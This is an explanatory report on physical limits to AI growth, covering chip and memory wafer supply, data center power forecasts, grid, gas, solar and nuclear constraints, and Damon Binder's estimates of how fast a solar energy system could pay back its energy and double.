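The world made about 3.8 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, so the 2.5-fold path needs at least seven times as many by 2032. Output of these wafers grew about 30% in the year to the end of 2025, and seven years at that rate would raise it a little over sixfold. For about 1,400 of its machines to be in use, ASML would have to keep raising its output 30% a year through 2032, and all of those machines would have to work on AI chips. The path also needs about 70 million DRAM wafers a year, four times current world output by the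 rough estimate above. Growth of 2.5-fold a year through 2032 therefore looks unlikely, even with steady gains in efficiency.

The 1.5-fold path would be much easier if chips improved about 40-fold over Rubin by 2038, which is close to the estimated limit of present silicon. Better chips would then supply nearly all the growth, and the lower estimate is 2.4 million logic wafers a year, fewer than the world made in 2025. If efficiency stopped improving sooner, the number of machines needed would rise quickly.

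### Whether high prices can speed up expansion

Computing is worth far more than the equipment that makes the chips. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% as much. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dean and Dwarkesh Patel calculated that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could cover everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years. They call this a "fab capex overhang", meaning that buyers could afford many more fabs than exist.

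Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that major customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its EUV machines. Old chips have become more valuable. Dylan Patel has seen AI companies agree to rent H100s for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, when the full cost of owning and running one, spread over five years, is about $1.40 an hour.

However, investment takes years to increase chip production, and a fab ordered today will produce few chips before 2029. High computing prices also don't lead every supplier to charge more. According to Patel, ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved, so a shortage brings it more orders but not the large profits that would reward the risk of expanding quickly. To take that risk, a supplier would need to believe that demand would last for the life of a new factory. ASML's larger plans for 2027 suggest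 that some suppliers are starting to believe this, which makes a ceiling well above Patel's 200 GW more plausible by the early 2030s than in 2030 itself.

Buyers may also run short of money. Dylan Patel puts spending across the supply chain at about $1 trillion in 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 GW a year would cost $10 trillion annually, and the last year of the 2.5-fold path would cost about $21 trillion, around a sixth of the world's present economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Buyers could spend $10 trillion or more a year only if AI brought in many times its present revenue. "What growth models assume about machines, energy and demand" covers the dispute over whether chips would remain the slowest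 part of an economy that AI had largely automated.

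## How fast power plants and grids can be built

Data centers will probably use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. The main obstacle is timing, because developers can build a data center in one to two years, but a gas turbine ordered today takes about five years to arrive and a grid connection can take five to ten, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Giving every person a dedicated GPU would require far more power, 10 TW at the low end, and installing enough solar panels to supply it would take about a century at today's pace.

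### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA's November 2026 forecast of 1,000 TWh is slightly above its April forecast of 950 TWh. Gartner (2026), a market research company, expects over 1,200 TWh. Forecasts for the US vary even more.

| Forecast | Area | Starting point | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 1,000 TWh | 16% |
| Gartner | World | 447 TWh (2025) | Over 1,200 TWh | 22% |
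| Berkeley Lab | US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 22% |
| EPRI | US | 177 to 192 TWh (2024) | 380 to 790 TWh | 13 to 27% |
| S&P Global | US | 366 TWh (2025) | 728 TWh | 15% |

The Berkeley Lab figures come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the number of servers in use by the average power each draws, then adds the power used by storage, networking and cooling. Its main case assumes that AI chip shipments rise from 7 million a year in 2024 to 19 million in 2030 and that each chip lasts five years. It also assumes that servers training models run at 80% of capacity, while servers answering users run at 20% and draw 20% of their rated power when idle.

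The assumptions about answering users affect the 2030 total most. Increasing both 20% figures to 30% raises it by 133 TWh. Cutting shipments by 15% lowers it by 71 TWh, and shortening a chip's life to four years lowers it by 59 TWh.

Smith and colleagues forecast power demand from the amount of silicon that factories will turn into AI chips, assuming that power use depends on its area. Chip efficiency barely affects this kind of forecast, because a more efficient chip of the same size does more work for about the same electricity. Efficiency matters only if it changes how many chips companies buy or how hard they run them.

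The IEA also counts servers. It assumes that AI chip shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when companies would be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year. It lowers its forecast because of shortages of memory, packaging and power equipment. Gartner warns that grids will not be able to meet the demand it projects, so its figure may be closer to what companies want than to what they will get.

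The IEA and Berkeley Lab forecasts are hard to reconcile. If US data centers used 649 TWh, the IEA's total would leave about 350 TWh for the rest of the world. Gartner's figures already imply about that much use outside the US in 2026, since the US accounts for 204 TWh of Gartner's 565 TWh total, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. The forecasts conflict partly because Smith and colleagues assume that all custom AI chips, such as those Google designs for itself, go to the US.

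The IEA's figure also looks low next to current chip sales. Chipmakers now sell about 45 million H100-equivalents a year, by the estimate in the previous section. At 1.2 to 2.4 million per gigawatt, a year's sales would need 19 to 37 GW, so the industry may already be close to the rate the IEA expects in 2030.

*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, bases its scenarios on data center projects. The low case assumes that most of the data centers now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. The high case assumes that all the data centers in both groups are running by then, along with 30% of those in early planning.

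S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* has a higher 2030 figure than Berkeley Lab but slower growth, because it starts from a higher current figure. Berkeley Lab leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which would explain some of the gap if S&P Global counts it. Explaining the rest would require better data from operators.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts US data center capacity from both projects and chip sales. The forecast from projects is 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. If data centers draw half of their capacity on average, as Smith and colleagues assume, 118 GW is about 520 TWh a year, the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range. The forecast from chip sales reaches 207 GW by 2033, 63 GW more than BloombergNEF thinks energy constraints will allow.

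Recent forecasts of data center capacity have mostly been too low. US capacity reached 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had predicted, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). BloombergNEF then raised its 2030 forecast by 52% in seven months.

### The queue for the grid

The largest projects that BloombergNEF tracks are 10 GW each, so 10 GW is a convenient unit for comparing power sources. By Epoch AI's estimate, that much power could supply about 3.7 million GB200-generation GPUs. At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for an advanced data center, including chips, a 10 GW site would cost $400 to $500 billion.

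Most developers want a grid connection, because a large grid is more reliable and usually cheaper than a private power plant. But according to BloombergNEF, the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data-center demand in one year, so connecting a single 10 GW site in a year would roughly match the national record for all data centers combined.

Before a large customer or power plant connects, the grid operator studies whether the existing lines, transformers and power stations can handle it, and which upgrades must come first. Data centers, solar farms and gas plants all need these studies from the same operators. In Texas, the queue of large customers, about three-quarters of them data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever served is 85 GW. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting,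 according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

Companies will not build everything in these queues. Rystad Energy's *The $750 billion buildout* estimates that less than half of announced data-center capacity will be built. Utility Dive reports that US utilities forecast 90 GW of extra data-center demand by 2030, while the consultancy Grid Strategies thinks 65 GW is more likely. Speculative projects still delay the serious ones, since grid operators have to study them too. Some operators now demand larger deposits or let projects that are ready go first.

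The upgrades take longer than the studies. Transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local equipment, take two to three years to arrive. TechRadar, reporting on the IEA's November outlook, says renewable power projects take one to five years to build and transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Texas and PJM, the largest US grid region for data centers, also have no spare power for growth after 2027, according to the consulting firm ICF, as reported in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026).

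Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid connection capacity they reserve, so some of the shortage is unused capacity. A grid operator can connect a data center sooner if its owner agrees to cut power use, or switch to batteries, on the few days when the grid is short of power.

### Gas turbines on site

Developers who can't wait are planning their own gas plants. By August 2026, they had planned about 180 GW linked to US data centers, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the IEA's outlook. Few are close to completion. The IEA tracked 50 GW of these projects by satellite and found that work had not started on 75% of the capacity as of February 2026. It expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030.

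A private gas plant needs much more generating capacity than its data center uses. Turbines are available only 85 to 95% of the time, and data center operators want power at least 99.999% of the time, so the plant needs spare turbines. The IEA estimates that each gigawatt of demand requires 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. A 10 GW site would need 13 to 17 GW, about a quarter to a third of what the leading manufacturers can make in a year. Large turbines are cheaper per kilowatt but need more spare capacity, because each failure removes more power. At the IEA's prices, the plant for a 10 GW site would cost about $25 to $33 billion with either large or small turbines.

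The spare machines make the electricity more expensive. With turbines that are available 85% of the time, the IEA estimates $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with grid prices as low as $60 for large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana. Owners also need batteries because demand can change suddenly when thousands of chips start or stop together. In one case, demand at a training site rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a turbine to follow.

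Data centers are not the main cause of the turbine shortage. US buyers ordered 54 GW in 2025, a little over 40% of world orders, which implies a world total of about 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so filling those orders would take them more than two years. Only about 10% of the US orders were clearly for data centers, though another 24 GW went to states where data centers are common or growing fast. The IEA thinks some buyers ordered early because they feared having to wait.

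Manufacturers are expanding cautiously after a long period of weak sales. GE Vernova plans to raise annual production from 20 GW in 2026 to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to go from an average of 22 GW a year to 30 GW by 2028 to 2030. Both plan to do this within their existing factories. Like ASML's suppliers, each company has to decide whether demand will stay high long enough to justify a new factory.

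### Solar with batteries

Over a year, a solar panel averages 15 to 20% of its peak output, so a constant 10 GW takes 50 to 67 GW of panels. Supplying that power through a 14-hour night takes about 140 GWh of batteries, and cloudy weeks and winter require more. At round prices of $1 per watt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, the panels and the 140 GWh of batteries would cost very roughly $80 to $95 billion.

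Solar panels are easy to supply, since 10 GW of demand would need about a tenth of what the world installs in a year. The IEA found that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of a data center's use hour by hour at a competitive cost. The last 20% costs more, so most developers will probably combine solar with gas or a grid connection.

ICF expects 445 GW of new capacity, mainly solar and storage, to come online in the US by 2030, according to Howland. Even if all of it were solar panels, it would generate only 67 to 89 GW on average. That would supply seven to nine 10 GW sites, but homes and other businesses also need new power.

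### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants run day and night, which suits data centers, but they are slow to build. The last two large reactors built in the US, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years and cost over $30 billion for 2.2 GW. At that price, 10 GW would cost about $140 billion or more. The IEA's figures imply a much lower cost of around $4,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt, or $40 to $100 billion for 10 GW.

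Technology companies have therefore turned to existing plants and small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build mostly in factories. Microsoft has a contract for 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner plans to restart in 2027. Amazon has agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from Pennsylvania's Susquehanna plant, which already runs, so the deal adds no power to the grid. Plans for small reactors to supply data centers grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. The first commercial small reactors should start around 2030, so nuclear power can contribute little new supply before then.

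| Source | What 10 GW needs | Lead time | Cost | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | As much as the US has ever connected for data centers in a year | 5 to 10 years in many places | From $60 per MWh | Over 230 GW waiting in Texas |
| Gas on site | 13 to 17 GW of turbines | About 5 years for a turbine | $25 to $33 billion, plus fuel | More than two years of output ordered in 2025 |
| Solar and batteries | 50 to 67 GW of panels, 140 GWh or more of batteries | 1 to 5 years | About $80 to $95 billion | Shares the grid queue unless built on site |
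| Nuclear | About ten large reactors | About 10 years for the last US plant | $40 billion to over $140 billion | 45 GW of small reactors planned, first around 2030 |

### From 10 GW to 10 TW

Solar is the source that companies can add fastest, so it gives the best indication of how long the terawatt scenarios would take. The world installed roughly 600 GW of solar panels in each of 2024 and 2025. Counts differ by up to about 100 GW, partly because some measure the panels' output and others the smaller output of the equipment that feeds it into the grid. The average power added each year is

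600 GW × 15 to 20% = 90 to 120 GW.

At that constant rate, reaching 10 TW would take

10,000 GW ÷ 90 to 120 GW a year ≈ 80 to 110 years.

Panels last about 30 years, so the total would level off at around 3 TW and never get there.

Growth in solar installations shortens the time a lot. Installations grew by about a third in 2024 but by roughly a tenth in 2025. With the formula used for chips in the previous section, reaching 10 TW takes 23 to 26 years at 10% annual growth and 12 to 13 years at 30%. Annual installations would by then be about 6,000 GW at 10% growth and 16,000 GW at 30%. To reach 10 TW in these times, AI would have to use the output of every new panel. "How quickly a solar power system can pay back and copy itself" covers whether automated factories could go faster.

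### Fast and slow countries

China added more than 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, most of it solar and wind, while the US added somewhat over 50 GW. The new plants' average output is much lower than their capacity in both countries, but a 10 GW site would still be a small addition in China and a large one in the US.

US utilities are out of practice at building for rapid growth, because electricity demand grew only 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. EPRI expects it to grow 2 to 3.6% a year from now on, depending on data centers, which Smith and colleagues estimate will account for a third of the growth to 2030. Texas has exceeded expectations most, with 8.9 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, compared with BloombergNEF's forecast of 7.4 GW.

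Data centers in Europe are less able to avoid grid queues by generating power from gas on site, because gas costs about three times as much there as in the US. The IEA estimates that electricity from on-site gas costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour in Europe, while industrial customers there pay about $150 on average. Nearly all on-site gas plants for data centers are therefore in the US.

China has plentiful power, but its companies are short of advanced chips, largely because of US export rules on memory. The IEA also reports that developers there have canceled many data centers after senior officials warned against building too many. The US has the chips but struggles to connect them to the grid.

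### Local opposition

Communities are increasingly pushing back against data centers over electricity prices and the environment, the IEA reports. Democratic victories in the November 2026 US midterm elections, including in the major data-center hubs of Texas and Georgia, could bring closer scrutiny of new projects, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*.

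Residents have already stopped some data center projects. Amazon withdrew plans for a 1.1 GW campus in Louisa County, Virginia, in July 2025 after residents objected to its water use and the loss of farmland, according to Latitude Media's *Early-stage data centers are driving up US power demand forecasts* (2025). In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, according to the IEA.

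These cases show that a project can fail for lack of consent even when chips, money and land are available. They don't show that opposition will limit the national total, because developers can move, and EPRI finds that they are already spreading to states with faster permits. But power lines and gas plants also need permission, often from many communities along a route, and the dispute has reached state and national politics. Goldman Sachs thinks 52 GW of data-center capacity could come online in 2028, but that policy changes after the midterm elections could slow growth, according to The Business Times.

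### Whether power is the tightest limit on AI

Power looks like the tightest limit in terms of time. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, whereas turbines ordered now would arrive around 2031. BloombergNEF's 63 GW gap roughly measures the chips that US data centers could buy by 2033 but would lack the electricity to run. The firm also calculates that, if the grid never connects more than 10 GW of data centers a year, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas power by 2035 to meet even its lower forecast.

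Some argue that buyers will find power anyway because it costs little compared with chips. The gas plant for a 10 GW site would cost 5 to 8% as much as the data center. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kW, so paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 adds about 20 cents an hour to the cost of running a chip that AI companies rent for up to $2.40 an hour. Few of them would leave chips idle to avoid that increase.

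The largest on-site power project so far, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and cut back when it got a 150 MW grid connection. Large cloud companies have contracted for 135 GW of clean power, 70% of it in the past two years, according to S&P Global (2026). Only a small share of turbine orders have come directly from data centers, so these companies could get more turbines by outbidding other buyers. Utilities would then wait longer for turbines and household bills might rise, which would probably strengthen local opposition.

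High prices can probably bring in enough power for tens of gigawatts of new AI demand a year, with delays and at some cost to other users, but they are much less likely to do so for hundreds. World electricity generation for all purposes grew about 3% in 2025, or roughly 110 GW of average power. If lithography allowed 200 GW of new AI chips a year by 2030, as Dylan Patel estimates, and they drew 70% of that on average, they would need 140 GW of extra power every year. Chips and power would then both have to grow far faster than currently planned, and a shortage of either would hold back the other.

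## How quickly a solar power system can pay back and copy itself

Today's solar power systems take about a year to generate the energy used to build them. If solar had to supply all the energy for its own expansion, it could not double faster than about every eight months. Thin plastic panels that last only a year could in principle cut the doubling time to between two weeks and a month, even counting the factories that make them. Nobody has built such a system, and the robots and chips it needs may take longer to copy than the panels.

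### Why payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is the time a power system needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build, from mining the raw materials to connecting the cables. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ, a million joules) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. A field of 1,000 such panels delivers 10,000 MJ a day, enough to make 100 more, so the field can grow by at most 10% a day. For any payback time T, the growth rate g has the limit

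g ≤ 1/T,

and the shortest doubling time is 0.69T, or about seven days here. The field doubles before any panel has paid back, because the new panels supply energy for more panels as soon as they are in place. If half the energy went to other uses, doubling would take 14 days.

This limit applies only to a system that has to power its own growth. A small industry can draw energy from the rest of the economy, and solar once did. pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013) reports that Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University found that around 2008 the industry used 75% more energy to make and install panels than its panels produced. The industry probably became a net producer in 2012.

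An industry growing at a rate g uses gT times its energy output to build new systems, where T is the energy payback time. *Can we afford storage?* (Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2014) reports that solar capacity was growing about 60% a year in the early 2010s, a continuous rate of 0.47 per year. If it grew that fast in 2008, when new systems used 1.75 times the industry's output, the payback time then was about 1.75 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 3.7 years.

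Panels have improved a lot since then. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time at about one year, depending on location. The 2025 edition, from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, gives 0.9 years for systems in southern Europe and 1.1 in the north. It also reports that installed capacity grew about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024. At that rate, building new systems takes roughly a quarter of the energy that existing ones produce, so payback time is not what limits solar's growth today. It would matter if solar became the main energy source of an economy growing many times faster than today's.

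### Payback with today's technology

The one-year payback time counts solar electricity as the fuel that power stations would have burned to generate it. Fraunhofer ISE assumes that power stations are 35% efficient, so each unit of solar electricity counts as almost three units of fuel. If factories used only electricity, this conversion would not change the payback time, because their consumption would be multiplied by the same factor. But if they used only heat from fuel, and electricity had to replace it one for one, the payback time would be 1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9 years. In an economy that ran entirely on solar electricity, it would probably be between one and 2.9 years.

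Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated the figure from economic statistics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labor. In a related analysis from June 2026, he calculated how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace its equipment, including everything its suppliers need. With electricity in place of fossil fuels and today's solar farms generating it, power generation is by far the slowest:

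| Industry | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power generation | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 19 days | 13 days |
| Material handling equipment | 17 days | 12 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 7 days |

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, since power generation with the 2017 mix pays back in about a month, but they would emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out. Nuclear plants could in principle pay back within weeks, but they are large and take a long time to build. Binder therefore looked for the solar power system with the shortest payback time that known physics allows.

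### The energy needed to make materials

Making a kilogram of material takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, for example, and separating them takes at least as much energy as the iron would release by rusting. For most materials the minimum is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram.

Industry already makes the common metals with fairly close to the minimum possible energy. Steel takes about 13 MJ per kilogram, compared with a minimum of 6.6, and aluminum takes 76, compared with a minimum of 29. These figures overstate the gap, because they count electricity as the fuel that power stations burn to generate it. The best iron and aluminum plants use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Getting closer would take more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and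 that equipment takes energy to build. Copper is an exception, because most of the energy used to make it goes into crushing and processing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Better processes could therefore cut the energy in a solar system by a factor of three or four at most. Using less material could save much more. A silicon panel weighs 11.6 kg per square meter by Fraunhofer ISE's figures, and two-thirds of that is glass. The panel Binder designed weighs 0.1 kg per square meter.

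Gradual improvement of today's panels would not cut the payback time to ten days. Fraunhofer ISE found that each doubling of total panel production has cut the payback time by 12.8%. At that rate, falling from a year to ten days would take 26 doublings, or tens of millions of times as many panels as the world has ever made.

### A panel like plastic mulch

Binder's panel is a film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, similar to the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. A machine rolls it out on the ground and fastens it with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometer thick captures about 99% of the light it can use, while silicon wafers are about 140 micrometers thick. The film has two perovskite layers, the upper one for visible light and the lower one for near-infrared. Most of the remaining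 material protects these layers. Plastic sheets account for about half of the energy used to make the panel, and a thin aluminum oxide barrier against moisture accounts for another 30%.

Making the film takes 4.08 MJ per square meter with today's processes. Binder assumes a sunny site, which receives an average of 200 W per square meter over day and night, a panel efficiency of 25%, and losses of 20% from dust, heat and wiring:

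200 W × 25% × 0.8 = 40 W per square meter
4.08 million joules ÷ 40 W ≈ 102,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 days

Silicon panels can't come close to this. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) lists 16.6 to 19.9 kWh of electricity per square meter (60 to 72 MJ) for turning a finished wafer into the newest common type of silicon cell. A panel with an efficiency of 22% would need about three weeks in the same sunlight to generate the electricity used in that step alone, not counting the energy needed to make the silicon, glass or frame.

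### Batteries and power lines

Solar panels alone supply power only by day and only where they stand, so Binder adds copper wiring, converters that raise the voltage, about 12 hours of battery storage, and a 1,000 km line to wherever the power is needed.

The battery stores energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and releases it by letting the iron rust in air. It returns only about 55% of the energy put into it, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but the ore costs almost nothing, and lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. The field needs about 50% more panels to make up for losses in the battery and the line.

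| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Payback time | Payback time at the thermodynamic floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Wiring, converters and 1,000 km line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The power line and the equipment that feeds it now take more energy to build than the panels and batteries combined. The payback time therefore depends heavily on distance, rising from 4.3 days with no line to 28 days with a 3,000 km line.

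Battery storage saves energy on long routes. Without it, the line carries all the power around midday and nothing at night. Resistance losses rise with the square of the current, so the line needs about 2.5 times as much aluminum to limit them. At 1,000 km, the energy payback time is 12.3 days without batteries, two days longer than with them.

### Why short-lived panels win

Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors, which is a good use of material when the economy grows slowly but not when it doubles every few weeks.

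Suppose every panel lasts for a time L. A fleet that produces power P and spends all of it on expansion adds P/T of new capacity each day. The panels that wear out today are the ones that factories made L days ago, when the fleet was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Subtracting them from the additions gives

gT = 1 − e^(−gL).

A solar panel that generates the energy used to make it in one year and lasts 25 years returns 25 times that energy over its life. A panel that does so in a tenth of a year but lasts only one year returns 10 times. The durable panel would be better if demand were constant. But when all output is reinvested in making more panels, the durable panel's later output arrives too late to matter. A fleet of durable panels then doubles in about eight months, while a fleet of short-lived ones doubles in 25 days.

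At a 13-day doubling time, panels that are a year old would make up a negligible share of the fleet, so replacing them would take almost no energy. Once growth stopped, the whole system would need replacing every year, which would take about 3% of its output given a payback time of 10.4 days. The economy would presumably switch to durable panels at that point.

### Counting the factories

The 10.4 days cover the energy to make and install the system, but not the energy to build the smelters, factories and trucks involved. This omission hardly matters today, because a smelter runs for decades and makes a huge amount of metal, so building it adds little energy per tonne. It would matter more in a fast-growing economy, where most smelters are new and have produced little so far.

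Take a machine that took an energy K to build and makes n products a day, each of which needs an energy e to make directly. If the stock of machines grows at a rate g, the average machine is 1/g days old, or 20 days at 5% growth a day. It has made n/g products, so each product carries gK/n of the machine's energy. The total per product is

e + gK/n = e × (1 + gb), where b = K/(ne).

The breakeven time b is how long a machine must run before it has used as much energy as it took to build. An aluminum smelting cell, for example, produces about 810 tonnes of metal a year. This takes 23 times as much energy as building a cell designed to last a year, so the breakeven time is 365 ÷ 23 ≈ 16 days.

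Every step in building the solar system works the same way. If step *i* adds *t* days to the payback time directly and its equipment has a breakeven time *b*, it adds *t* × (1 + g*b*) days in total. Summing over all the steps gives

T = T0 + gM,

where T0 is the payback time if factories were free and M is the sum of each step's *t* × *b*. Binder estimated both for 36 processes:

| Process | Direct payback (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Contribution to M (days²) |
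|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon power devices | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| All other steps | 6.6 | about 8 | 54 |
| Total | 10.4 | 15 | 154 |

The devices in the third row are the switches in the voltage converters. Making them takes little energy, but building their factory takes a lot, so they contribute more than twice as much to M as copper does.

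The growth limit gT = 1 now contains g twice, because faster growth makes the factories younger and the payback time longer. Substituting T = T0 + gM gives a quadratic equation:

10.4g + 154g² = 1
g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 a day
doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.054 ≈ 13 days

Without counting the factories, the doubling time would be about 7 days. Including them nearly doubles it, and the payback time at the resulting growth rate is 18.7 days.

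### Delays

The calculation so far ignores the delay between when a factory spends energy on panels and when the system starts producing. If the economy could have used that energy to grow in the meantime, energy spent one doubling time early counts twice, and energy spent τ days early counts e^(gτ) times, where g is the economy's continuous growth rate per day.

The delays in making the solar system itself average about two and a half days. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but little of the energy used to make the system goes into those metals. Laying the panels takes less than a day, and the field then produces no power until sunrise.

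Factories take longer. Binder estimates two to three weeks for most and up to five for aluminum cells and the kilns that fire porcelain insulators, whose linings would crack if heated too quickly. Including these delays raises the doubling time from 13 to 16 days.

Both figures assume that all the factories are next to each other. Otherwise, materials also have to travel between steps and wait for loading. Binder tried delays of up to 12 days on every link in the supply chain, and in each of his designs the doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

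Construction times of two to five weeks are very fast compared with the eight months it took to build the fastest data center mentioned above, or the two to three years it takes to build a chip factory. Binder assumes abundant robots that work around the clock and deliveries that arrive exactly when needed. These assumptions are more optimistic than any about the chemistry, and more energy could not make up for delays caused by permits or a single missing part.

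### Raw materials

Faster copying does not help if the materials run out. Binder compared the mass of each scarce element in his design with known reserves, the deposits that companies can now mine profitably. The last column shows reserves divided by the mass needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Average power at which reserves run out |
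|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | At most 0.19 | About 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | About 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | About 0.5 PW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | About 0.5 PW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | About 1.1 PW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | About 3.2 PW |

The first shortages would come at about three times today's total energy use of 20.8 TW. The perovskite layers contain both cesium and iodine. Seawater holds far more iodine than mines do, but extracting it would cost more. Cesium would be harder to find, but Binder thinks perovskites without it should work. He names no substitute for tin. Nickel deposits that companies can't yet mine profitably are at least 2.5 times as large as reserves.

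Binder's own figures suggest that copper would run short before panels covered most of the land, which is earlier than he states. All known copper deposits, including the unprofitable ones, hold about 1,500 million tonnes, enough for 1.7 PW, while he estimates that panels on all land would produce 6 PW. Aluminum could probably replace some of the copper.

These limits are still much looser than those for today's solar farms. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a solar plant contains about 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt. If that figure is per megawatt of peak output, copper reserves would be enough for only about 30 TW of average output.

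Once the fleet stopped growing, a one-year panel life would also strain material supplies. A 100 TW system would need 9 million tonnes of new iodine every year, more than present reserves, unless factories recovered nearly all of it from the old film.

### How much errors would change the result

Much of this design is untested at scale. Perovskite cells of this type have reached efficiencies of about 28% in laboratories, but nobody has shown that a thin film of them can last a year outdoors. The battery's carbon-based catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours. Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and used its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, to work out the lightest plant for each process and how long it would take to build. None of the 36 plants has been drawn up in detail, and a model can easily leave out a pump, a spare or a safety margin.

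The formula above shows how much such errors would matter. The figures below leave out delays.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| The film lasts a month instead of a year | 13 days |
| Factories take twice as much energy to build | 16 days |
| No batteries | 19 days |
| Panels take ten times as much energy to make | 26 days |
| Factories as they are today | 32 days |
| The whole system takes ten times as much energy | 81 days |
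| Today's solar farms | 1.1 years |

A film that wears out early would barely slow growth, because panels account for less than a fifth of the energy used to build the system and most panels would be new anyway. Adding heavy layers to make the film last would slow growth more. A weaker catalyst would cut the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so the system would need a few percent more panels. If no cheap battery worked, factories could run only in daylight and the system would double in 19 days, or 23 with delays.

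The 32-day figure is the best check on Claude's estimates. Binder calculated it by giving his solar power system the factories and supply chains in the 2017 economic tables instead of the lighter ones Claude designed. Most of Claude's plants need one to six times less energy to build, relative to what they process, than the matching industries. The largest gap is in trucking, where the design needs 19 times less because its trucks run day and night.

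Based on these checks, a doubling time of one to three months for the energy system looks fairly robust if robots can do the work, but doubling in two weeks would require nearly everything to go right.

Earlier proposals for self-copying machines were slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt for a colony of small machines that would turn dirt, air and sunlight into more solar cells and machines. It gives the colony's copying time as 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 140 days. A lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would have weighed 100 tons and taken a year to copy itself. Nobody has built either system, so they are a weak test of Binder's figures, but they show how much the copying time depends on the assumed speed of each machine.

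### Robots and chips

An energy payback calculation gives only an upper limit on the growth rate, because an economy cannot grow faster than its slowest essential part. If power systems doubled in two weeks, something else would probably be slower. Machine tools, for example, take at least 20 days to double with today's methods.

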